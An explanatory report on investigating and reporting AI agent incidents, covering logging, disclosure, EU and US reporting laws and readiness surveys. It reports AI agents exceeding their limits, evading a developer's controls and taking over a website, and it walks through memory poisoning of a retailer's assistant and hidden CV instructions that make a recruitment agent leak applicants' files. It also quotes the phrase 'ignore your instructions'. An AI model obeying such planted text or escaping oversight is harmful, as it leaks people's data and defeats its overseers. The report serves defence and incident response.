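| What did the attacker change? | Nothing found | The staff note on sofa warranties, with the old and new text attached |
| What did the assistant do? | Read orders and sent emails from a valid account | Every chat in which it read the changed note, with each order lookup and email |
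| Who approved the emails? | No entry | Nobody, because the design required no approval |
| Whose permissions did it use? | The assistant's account | The assistant's account, with no delegation to other agents |
| Which version was running? | The product's name | The product, model, settings and standing instructions, with version numbers |
| What was the root cause? | Probably an error by the assistant | Outsiders' messages could change notes that affected other customers |
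| What did the team fix? | Revoked credentials and blocked the address | The same, and also restored the old note, stopped outsiders' edits and replayed the attack |

The conventional report is useful because it identifies the customers whose details were sent out by email, so the retailer can warn them, and it leads to a fix that stops the leak. But the assistant would still have the false note and would keep telling customers about the fee in chat.

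Only the AI-aware report shows that this was an attack. A reader of the conventional report would reasonably conclude that the assistant had invented the fee and sent the emails by mistake, which might count as a control incident. The message of 2 March makes this an AI security incident. The recovery team can also use this evidence to confirm that the memory was clean on 1 March and to trace any weekly digest or other note that copied the fee.

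It also lets the company answer questions from outside. Customers who heard about the fee but never gave an order number don't appear in the email records, but the chat log identifies them. The vendor learns that the problem lies in how the product writes to memory and can warn its other customers. If the report attributed the incident to a single odd answer, the vendor would have little reason to look further.

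Neither report identifies the attacker beyond an email address and a bank account. The reports also can't show how often a similar message would deceive the assistant; measuring that requires new tests.

A careful handler could have put every fact from the right-hand column into the conventional report if the logs existed. The scheme is therefore most useful before an incident, as a list of what to log. If the retailer had deleted the attacker's chat, even a carefully completed AI-aware form would list the attacker's message as "unknown".

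### How much storage would this take?

Suppose the retailer's assistant completes 200 runs a day with 30 steps each. At every step the model receives an average of 40,000 tokens of context. A token is a word or part of a word and takes up about four bytes. Storing every context whole would require:

200 × 30 × 40,000 × 4 bytes = 960,000,000 bytes, or 0.96 GB a day

Over 180 days this comes to about 173 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A company with a thousand times as many runs would need about 173 TB, and images or long documents would add more.

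Most of that text is repeated. The context at step 12 usually contains everything from step 11 plus the latest result, so the log can store the starting context once and then only what changes. For example, a context that starts at 25,500 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step averages 40,000 over 30 steps and ends at 54,500. The retailer would store 54,500 tokens for the run instead of 1.2 million. If 20,000 of the starting tokens are standing instructions shared by every run, it can store those once for all runs.

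| What the retailer stores | Per day | In 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every context whole | 960 MB | 173 GB |
| The start of each run, then only changes | 43.6 MB | 7.8 GB |
| The same, with shared instructions stored once | 27.6 MB | 5 GB |
| A 512-byte record of each step, without the full context | 3.1 MB | 0.6 GB |

Storing only the changes cuts the total by about 95% without losing any text, but if one change is missing, the investigator can't reliably rebuild any later context in that run. Many agents also shorten or summarise a long context partway through, and the summary may leave out the hostile instruction. The log should therefore keep a new full copy whenever an agent shortens its context. It should also keep any reasoning that the software discards between steps, since the next context won't contain it.

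The 512-byte figure comes from tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues. For each source the agent consulted, their record holds a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. An investigator can use the hash to prove that a stored copy is genuine, but can't recover the text from it if nobody kept a copy.

For a business of the retailer's size, privacy is a bigger concern than disk space. The 5 GB log contains the same names, addresses and complaints as the 173 GB one. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. For agents that handle money or other sensitive tasks, they suggest a longer period from the start. Even six months, the minimum EU law sets for some AI logs, may be too short for an attack that someone plants gradually.

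The retailer could keep memory changes, and the messages that led to them, for much longer than ordinary chats. This would preserve the evidence most relevant to memory poisoning while exposing fewer customers than keeping every chat that long. At 40 new notes a day and roughly 1,000 bytes each, a year of memory changes takes up about 15 MB.

### Altered and missing records

An attacker who controls an agent may be able to use the agent to rewrite its log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and storing entries so that nobody can change them later, or at least so that changes can be detected. It also recommends logging events including memory updates, permission checks and access to credentials.

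Bindschaedler and colleagues link log entries to make changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The researchers tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The links alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed changes to the final entry because no later entry stores its hash. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 exposed those changes too.

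A dishonest operator could still keep two internally consistent versions of the log and show them to different people. The researchers detected this only when the operator had published a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, where nobody can replace it unnoticed. They consider publishing hashes this way worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The retailer's internal investigation needs only linked entries and storage that can't be overwritten. Hugging Face might have wanted more than that from OpenAI, which held nearly all the evidence about its own agents.

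These methods protect only entries that reached the log. If an agent finds a way to act without going through the recorder, the log can be intact and still omit the attack. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that they don't guarantee completeness, and that nobody can trust new entries after an attacker has taken over the whole machine. Investigators should compare the agent's log with records the agent can't reach. If the retailer's email server shows a message that the assistant's log doesn't, something is wrong with the log.

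Some attackers may try to stay out of the report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack to evade it, and they find little research on this for agents. The retailer's attacker might have spread the false policy over five harmless-looking messages, or planted it and waited for the chat records to expire before using it. If a company stores only the runs that triggered an alert, an attacker who avoids the alert leaves no record. Also storing a random sample of the other runs would make evasion less certain.

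### Evidence to keep and information to disclose

A log detailed enough to reconstruct the attack will contain customers' personal data and the retailer's business secrets. Most readers of the report need neither. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence an organisation stores from the information it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for a public report, a technical reproduction and a court case. Ezell and colleagues make a similar division between what goes in a report by default and what investigators can request. The retailer might apply it like this:

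| Item | Kept by the retailer | Given to investigators | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's message | Full text | Full text, marked as hostile | A description of the method |
| Customers' chats | Full text, with restricted access | Relevant parts, with names removed | The number of people affected |
| Changed note | Every version | The versions before and after | A summary of the change |
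| Standing instructions | Every version | The version in use, on request | Nothing |
| Credentials | Labels and times of use | The same | Nothing |

Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit a duty to report incidents by attacking a company only to force it to disclose confidential information. Publishing aggregate figures instead of individual reports helps, but fake reports can defeat this protection. Suppose an authority publishes average losses once five companies have reported. A competitor who submits four of the five reports can calculate the loss in the fifth.

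A report that quotes the hostile message can, like the logs, carry the attack to any AI tool that reads it, such as one the vendor uses to summarise reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could exploit agents that write or analyse reports to leak information or hide it in the text. The retailer should put the message in a separate, clearly labelled attachment, although a label isn't a reliable defence.

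One proposal is for public reports to use fixed categories instead of a written account, with each category broad enough to cover several incidents. "Memory poisoning at a furniture retailer in March" could identify the company to anyone in the trade, while "attack on a customer-service agent" probably wouldn't. The broader label can support statistics and general warnings, but it doesn't help another company find the same weakness. The vendor and investigators need a more detailed report.

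Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that lets an organisation disclose the evidence selectively. It encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The auditor can check that the decrypted text matches the sealed log. The time and tool name of every event remain readable, so the auditor can notice a suspicious gap and ask for more. This depends on the operator's cooperation, and a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

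Removing names creates a smaller problem, because it can also remove evidence. In the retailer's case, an automatic filter would delete the attacker's email address as personal data, but that address is also the best clue to which other companies the attacker has targeted. The retailer should keep the original and record every removal, so that an investigator can ask for a missing detail.

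## Who must be told about an AI incident, and where do reports go?

The furniture retailer has to report the attack on its assistant because customers' details leaked, whether or not AI was involved. The EU and Britain have nearly identical versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under both, an organisation that discovers a personal data breach has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the retailer's team finds the emails to the attacker at 3 p.m. on Monday 23 March, it has until 3 p.m. on Thursday. It must also warn the affected customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high, as it probably is when a criminal has their addresses.

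The GDPR covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, so the retailer would have to report even if it still thought the assistant had sent the emails by mistake. Other duties depend more on how an organisation classifies the event. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a presentation by Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll for the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that this classification can determine which legal and contractual reporting duties apply.

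### General cybersecurity rules

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies mostly to medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. A hospital may therefore have to report a hijacked AI agent even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

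Financial firms in the EU have a shorter first deadline under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, once CISA's implementing rule takes effect.

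Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products to report, within 24 hours, a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting.

These laws can cover an AI incident that disrupts systems or exposes data, but they may not cover one in which an agent uses a valid account to buy something its operator didn't want.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where it happened.

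An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

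Providers must report as soon as they establish that the AI system caused the incident, or that it reasonably likely did. The deadline is normally 15 days after they become aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. They can send an incomplete report first.

The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For an agent with a poisoned memory, this is another reason to disconnect and copy the memory before cleaning it. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

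The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, will often notice a problem first. In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider can't be reached or doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, according to the law firm Freshfields.

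Article 73 is also meant to prevent duplicate reports. Providers of some high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties report only breaches of fundamental rights under it. The draft guidance counts the duties in NIS2 and DORA as equivalent, and Latham & Watkins, another law firm, explains that these providers report all other incidents under their sector's own rules. For example, a bank that built its own credit-scoring agent would report under Article 73 if the agent discriminated against applicants, and under DORA if it brought down the bank's systems.

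### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who receives some reports, as well as the dates. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model now usually reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. A small firm that builds the same product on someone else's model still reports to a national authority.

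Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 because it was not among the postponed provisions. But the rules that define high-risk systems, and most of the requirements for them, now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

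A provider can therefore argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system to report on. Article 73 will probably produce few compulsory reports before the end of 2027.

The delay also affects the rules on logs. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, these articles don't prescribe entries for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. A company could comply and still be unable to reconstruct an attack on its agent.

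Six months of logs would also not have reached back to the Claude Opus 4.6 break-in of January 2026, which Anthropic didn't find until August. Companies can keep logs longer, but the GDPR requires a good reason to store personal data, and a general wish for more evidence may not be enough.

### Reports from the largest developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began earlier, on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

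The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Commitment 9 gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep their documentation for at least five years.

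Three incidents involving OpenAI show how unclear the reporting threshold is. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI also reported an incident from May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website. The Commission confirmed receiving the report (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Hennis doubts that the law required it, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents filling a dormant wiki with chatter is far from serious harm to property (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Hennis writes for a training company, and the Commission didn't say which provision the report fell under.

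The third incident is known as RubyGems, after a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents of this kind, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act largely excludes testing models that aren't yet on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

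The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they have changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

### California and New York

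California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

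Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm. They cover death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's files, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' evasion of OpenAI's controls fit the fourth type.

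New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority or AI Office | One of four serious harms | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
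| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
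| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data | Data protection authority, and affected people if the risk is high | Personal data breach | 72 hours for the authority |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a listed sector | National cyber response team or authority | Significant incident, including one that could cause severe harm | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| DORA | Financial firm | Financial regulator | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after awareness |
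| CIRCIA, once CISA's rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure company | CISA | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 after a payment |

### A hijacked agent that has not harmed anyone yet

Suppose a recruitment agency in Lyon uses an AI agent to rank job applicants. A small software company sells the agent as a cloud service to this agency and dozens of others. Assume the postponed high-risk rules already apply.

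On 1 February, an applicant submits a CV with hidden instructions. The agent follows them and saves a note in its memory to send shortlisted applicants' files to an outside address whenever a certain bank is hiring. The bank isn't hiring until April. An analyst finds the note on 10 February.

An outsider has taken partial control of the agent, so this is an AI security incident. But it hasn't caused any of the four harms, and Article 73 doesn't apply. The GDPR probably doesn't require a report either, because no applicant's data has leaked. NIS2 generally exempts small companies, and the Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out pure cloud services. The software company could therefore fix the agent without telling any authority, and the other agencies might never learn that they should check their agents' memories.

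The answer changes if the analyst is slower, or if the applicant planted a different instruction.

| What has happened by the time the analyst finds the note | Article 73 | GDPR breach report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | Probably not |
| The agent has sent 300 applicants' files to the attacker | Arguably, as a breach of fundamental rights | Yes, within 72 hours |
| The note told the agent to reject everyone over 50, and it did | Yes, if this broke EU equality law | Probably not |

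Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EchoLeak, ShareLeak and Reprompt fall outside Article 73 unless they cause one of the listed harms.

A reasonable argument for requiring reports only after harm is that attackers send many malicious prompts that fail, and reporting each one would overwhelm the authorities with trivial cases. But lawmakers could set a threshold between a failed prompt and a serious injury. For instance, they could require a report when an outsider has changed an agent's memory, or when an agent has entered another organisation's systems. NIS2 already covers incidents that could cause severe damage, so EU regulators have experience with reporting rules that don't require actual harm.

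The Code of Practice goes a little further for the largest developers. Hennis notes that signatories don't have to report individual near-misses but must take them into account when they reassess their risks. The recruitment software company isn't covered because it didn't develop the model.

### Where to send a voluntary report

The software company could still share what it learned. The four best-known public channels serve different purposes, and none fully replaces telling the other customers directly.

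| Channel | What it accepts | Who can see it | Would it take the Lyon case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Private reports of incidents affecting AI systems | A trusted group, with identities removed | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Published accounts of harm or near-harm | Everyone | Once somebody has written about it publicly |
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | News reports, which software collects and sorts | Everyone | Only if the press covers it |
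| CVE records | Security flaws in products | Everyone | The flaw, but not the attack on the agency |

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, set up its scheme with a group of companies in 2024. The scheme suits an organisation that wants to warn others without naming itself. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it was designed for AI systems in general, so it may miss details specific to agents.

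The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is better for researchers and journalists because anyone can read the entries and check the original accounts. The OECD's monitor covers far more news, but its totals also depend on how interested journalists are in AI incidents, so a year with twice as many entries may not have had twice as many incidents. Neither will normally include an attack that the victim kept secret.

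A CVE record gives one flaw an identifier that security teams and their software use worldwide. This works well when a customer has to install a fix or check which products are affected, but it is poorly suited to an event like Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no single product flaw that anyone could patch.

### Can a duty to report also protect the reporter?

The strongest reason to make reporting compulsory is that the operator often has the only evidence, as Anthropic did with the Philadelphia tip, and often has a good reason to keep quiet. Under a voluntary system, most reports would come from companies that are already fairly open.

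A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that companies will, though. They worry that a report will reveal trade secrets, attract lawsuits or lead to a fine, so they have an incentive to decide that an incident falls below the reporting threshold. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, where concerns about exposing intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting.

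Lawmakers have tried to reduce this fear. The Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. But a developer that reports an incident to the AI Office could still face an investigation into what caused it.

EU aviation law goes much further. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and certain other staff to report listed safety events within 72 hours, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. The duty covers events that could have endangered an aircraft or a person if nobody had corrected them, so it includes many near-misses. A voluntary scheme collects other safety concerns.

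In return, the law protects the people who report. Official databases leave out their names, and employers generally can't punish them for what they reported. Authorities also don't bring most proceedings over unintentional violations they learned about only from the report, although national criminal law still applies. The protection doesn't apply if someone acted wilfully or showed severe disregard for an obvious risk. Aviation specialists call this approach "just culture".

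Pustozerova and colleagues take this as evidence that a reporting duty and non-punitive treatment are compatible, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73. With a duty to report near-misses and protection for honest mistakes, the on-call staff might have passed the June alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network to someone outside the team two weeks before the break-in.

The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation has licensed staff, certified aircraft and regulators with decades of experience, while almost any business can deploy an AI agent. The aviation rules also mainly protect individuals, whereas under the AI Act the company files the report and faces the fine. An AI version might therefore need to give companies, as well as individuals, a reason to report, such as lower fines for unintentional failures reported on time and higher fines for hidden ones.

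## How ready are organisations, and how good is the evidence?

A duty to report helps only if an organisation notices an incident and can explain it. At least ten surveys published in 2026 offer evidence on whether organisations can do this. Nearly all were paid for by companies that sell security products or by bodies that train security staff. When the surveys asked specifically about AI, usually only a minority of respondents said their organisation was formally prepared. But most answers are respondents' opinions of their own employers, and nobody checked how those employers performed.

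### Playbooks and exercises

The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 State of Cybersecurity survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, governance and security workers. The survey was published on 22 September and covered more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide, including 494 in Europe. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% said their organisation had run no exercises for AI incidents. Only 8% said theirs ran them regularly, while 17% said theirs included AI incidents in broader exercises. In the same survey, 48% said either that their organisation had no playbook for AI incidents or that they didn't know whether it had one.

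Some coverage gives a higher figure for organisations that have run no AI exercises. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, puts it at 71%, which is the European result. Mascellino also reports that 3% have mature, formal playbooks for AI incidents and 30% have not begun to address their response. These figures are probably European too, because others in the article match the European results, not the worldwide ones. For example, Mascellino reports that 60% of security professionals have contributed to AI policy, which is the European figure, while the worldwide figure is 56%. Lagonsin (2026), in *European cyber teams understaffed as AI threats rise*, presents the research as European from the start.

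The worldwide 64% includes the Europeans, so the figure for everyone else must be lower:

(0.64 × 1,800 − 0.71 × 494) ÷ 1,306 ≈ 0.61

About 61% of respondents outside Europe therefore reported no exercises, still a clear majority but ten percentage points below the figure in the headlines.

Only 30% said they had not begun, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that the other 97% have nothing. The remaining two-thirds must be somewhere in between, or unsure.

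Organisations that run exercises may not be rehearsing for the incidents that existing playbooks are least suited to. ISACA lists three scenarios: exposure of sensitive data through AI systems, AI-assisted phishing and fraud, and staff misuse of generative AI. A company that rehearsed its response to a convincing phishing email could count as having run an AI exercise. Probably well below 8% of organisations regularly rehearse for an agent that is hijacked or that exceeds its limits unprompted.

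Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reaches a similar view in *Thought for the week*. Many organisations have tested their cyber response plans in exercises and real attacks, Hengesbaugh writes, but not many have updated their playbooks for AI incidents. This is one person's impression, and the firm advises clients on such matters.

### Stopping an AI system and explaining what it did

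For its AI Pulse Poll, ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people who work in IT auditing, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, and released the first results in March. Of the respondents, 56% said they didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. While 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, 27% had little or none.

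The full results followed in May. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Only 12% said their organisation had one and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI security gap*.

The European answers were similar in a separate release covering 681 people who responded between 6 and 22 February (ISACA, 2026). Of these, 59% didn't know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour. Only 11% were completely confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious incident.

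These results describe what individuals know, which may differ from what their organisations can do. Suppose every company in the poll had a good shutdown procedure that its security team knew but its auditors and privacy staff had never needed to learn. If auditors and privacy staff made up 56% of the sample, the poll would give the same result. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but some of the 56% probably have colleagues who know the answer.

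Respondents may also have had different kinds of "AI system" in mind, which would make their answers hard to compare. The furniture retailer could block a public chatbot on its network in a minute and revoke its customer assistant's credentials in a few more. A bank whose loan software depends on a model might need days to move the work back to people.

Of the people who gave a time, 82% said an hour or less. This is reassuring only if they were right. A regular test would be the obvious way to check, but most organisations can't show that they run one.

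### Plans on paper

Sygnia, a company that helps clients respond to cyberattacks, surveyed more than 600 senior security decision-makers and published the results in April. Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey* (2026) reports that 99% of their organisations had a formal incident response plan, but 73% said their organisation would not be fully ready to respond under pressure if a significant cyberattack happened the next day. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* adds that only 33% rated their documented plan as highly effective.

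The 99% and 73% figures both concern cyberattacks in general, so neither measures readiness for AI incidents. Comparing them does show that having a plan proves little. A company could have a good, well-rehearsed plan that never mentions AI. Hinton points out that cyber insurance application forms leave the same gap, because an applicant can truthfully report a tested plan without ever having rehearsed an AI incident.

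Other sponsors asked about AI directly. Cohesity, which sells backup and recovery software, published a survey of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers in 12 countries on 16 September. Of the respondents, 39% said their response and recovery plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems, and 3% said their plans were suited to threats from frontier AI.

Darktrace, which sells security software that uses AI, surveyed 1,540 cybersecurity professionals in 14 countries. Intelligibberish's *77% of Security Teams Say They're Unprepared for AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents' organisations had a formal policy for deploying AI securely, and that 46% of them felt unprepared to defend against AI-driven attacks.

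The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 IT and security practitioners with sponsorship from the security company Backslash. When asked "How would you describe your organization's current approach to AI risk management?", 36% chose the answer describing a formal programme and 43% said they were in the early stages of developing policies (Bromiley, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, July 2026).

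An organisation can have a formal policy or risk programme without having a playbook. The retailer's policy might forbid staff to paste contracts into a chatbot without naming who is allowed to switch off the customer assistant on a Sunday. The answers about policies therefore probably overstate how many organisations are ready to respond.

Self-ratings were even lower in an earlier ISACA poll of 2,963 professionals about their priorities for 2026. Only 13% said their organisation was "very prepared" to manage the risks of generative AI.

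### Skills

In ISACA's September survey, 45% of respondents named the security of large language models in operation as a skills gap among cybersecurity professionals, up from 33% in 2025 and 24% in 2024. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Increased Cybersecurity Risks Following AI Adoption* covers a survey of 2,000 IT decision-makers commissioned by Fastly, which sells web security and content delivery. In that survey, 53% said their teams lacked the AI-specific expertise to address emerging threats. Among respondents whose organisations had embraced AI, 51% reported confusion over who handles incident response.

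The rise in ISACA's figure may partly reflect growing awareness. A security manager whose company had no language models in 2024 had little reason to list the skill as missing. The result is still useful because respondents are reporting a weakness, which they have less reason to exaggerate than a strength.

### Incidents that organisations report

Check Point, which makes security software, surveyed 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals and published the results on 26 May. Of those surveyed, 54% had faced an AI-related security incident, and another 24% lacked the visibility to tell whether they had (IT Brew, *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*). Check Point used three categories of incident: unauthorised use of AI tools (41%), attacks that used AI-generated content, such as phishing or deepfakes (37%), and leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services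 (32%).

Other surveys produced even higher figures. In the SANS survey, 78% of practitioners reported AI-assisted attacks in the past year, with 45% reporting confirmed attacks and 33% only suspected ones. Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Pogorelec reports that 95% of these companies had at least one insider incident in the previous 12 months with some link to an AI agent or similar software. Respondents also estimated that an insider incident of any kind takes about seven hours to detect and another eight to respond to.

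The table groups the main results by what they measure.

| What it measures | Result | Survey | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 99% have an incident response plan of some kind | Sygnia, April | 600+ senior security decision-makers |
| Plans | 48% have no AI playbook or don't know of one | ISACA, September | 1,800+ security professionals |
| Plans | 39% say their plans comprehensively cover attacks on AI | Cohesity, September | 3,200 IT and security decision-makers |
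| Plans | 37% have a formal policy for deploying AI securely | Darktrace, 2026 | 1,540 cybersecurity professionals |
| Plans | 36% have a formal AI risk programme | SANS, July | 536 practitioners |
| Exercises | 64% have run none for AI incidents (71% in Europe) | ISACA, September | 1,800+ security professionals |
| Ability to investigate | 43% are highly confident they could explain an AI incident | ISACA, March | 3,400+ people in auditing, security and related work |
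| Ability to investigate | 79% say AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate | Trellix, October | 600 security chiefs |
| Ability to stop a system | 56% don't know how fast they could do it | ISACA, March | 3,400+, as above |
| Ability to stop a system | 12% have a documented process and test it regularly | ISACA, May | 3,400+, as above |
| Skills | 45% name language-model security as a gap | ISACA, September | 1,800+ security professionals |
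| Skills | 53% lack AI-specific expertise | Fastly, February | 2,000 IT decision-makers |
| Incidents suffered | 54% had an "AI-related security incident" | Check Point, May | 1,042 security and IT professionals |
| Incidents suffered | 78% saw confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks | SANS, July | 536 practitioners |
| Incidents suffered | 95% had an insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system | Trellix, October | 600 security chiefs |

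### From a phishing email to a hijacked agent

The last three rows measure different things, and none gives the share of organisations whose AI systems have been attacked. Suppose in one year a retailer's clerk receives a phishing email written with AI, and a colleague uses an unapproved chatbot to reword an advertisement. The company could answer yes to Check Point because of either event, though neither is an AI security incident or a control incident.

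Respondents also can't always tell whether an incident involved AI. A well-written phishing email may come from a language model or a criminal who writes well. This is presumably why so many SANS respondents only suspected AI's involvement.

Trellix's question comes closer to covering agents that misbehave, but it was so broad that almost every company could say yes. Of the 600 companies, 95% linked at least one insider incident to an AI or autonomous system, which is about 97% of the 587 that reported any insider incident. Pogorelec cautions that the 95% covers any linked incident and doesn't show how many were serious.

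A few answers do concern attacks on AI itself. In the SANS survey, 42% reported adversarial attacks on AI models, and 34% of Fastly's respondents at organisations that had embraced AI said that direct exploitation of AI tools had contributed to their most recent incident. These figures are surprisingly high, given how few such attacks researchers have documented. Respondents may have counted trivial attempts, such as a customer typing "ignore your instructions" into a chatbot. But respondents to an anonymous survey can also report incidents that their employers would never publish. If even a tenth of the 34% described real compromises, many would be missing from the public record.

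### Who pays and who answers

A security company benefits when a survey makes potential customers nervous. It also chooses the questions and decides which answers go in the headline, though this doesn't mean it invents numbers. Sygnia's report recommends simulations and arrangements with outside partners, which are forms of help that Sygnia provides. ISACA ends its press release on the poll with a list of its AI courses and credentials. Cohesity and Fastly hired research firms to run their surveys, which should make the fieldwork more reliable but doesn't remove the sponsors' interest in the questions.

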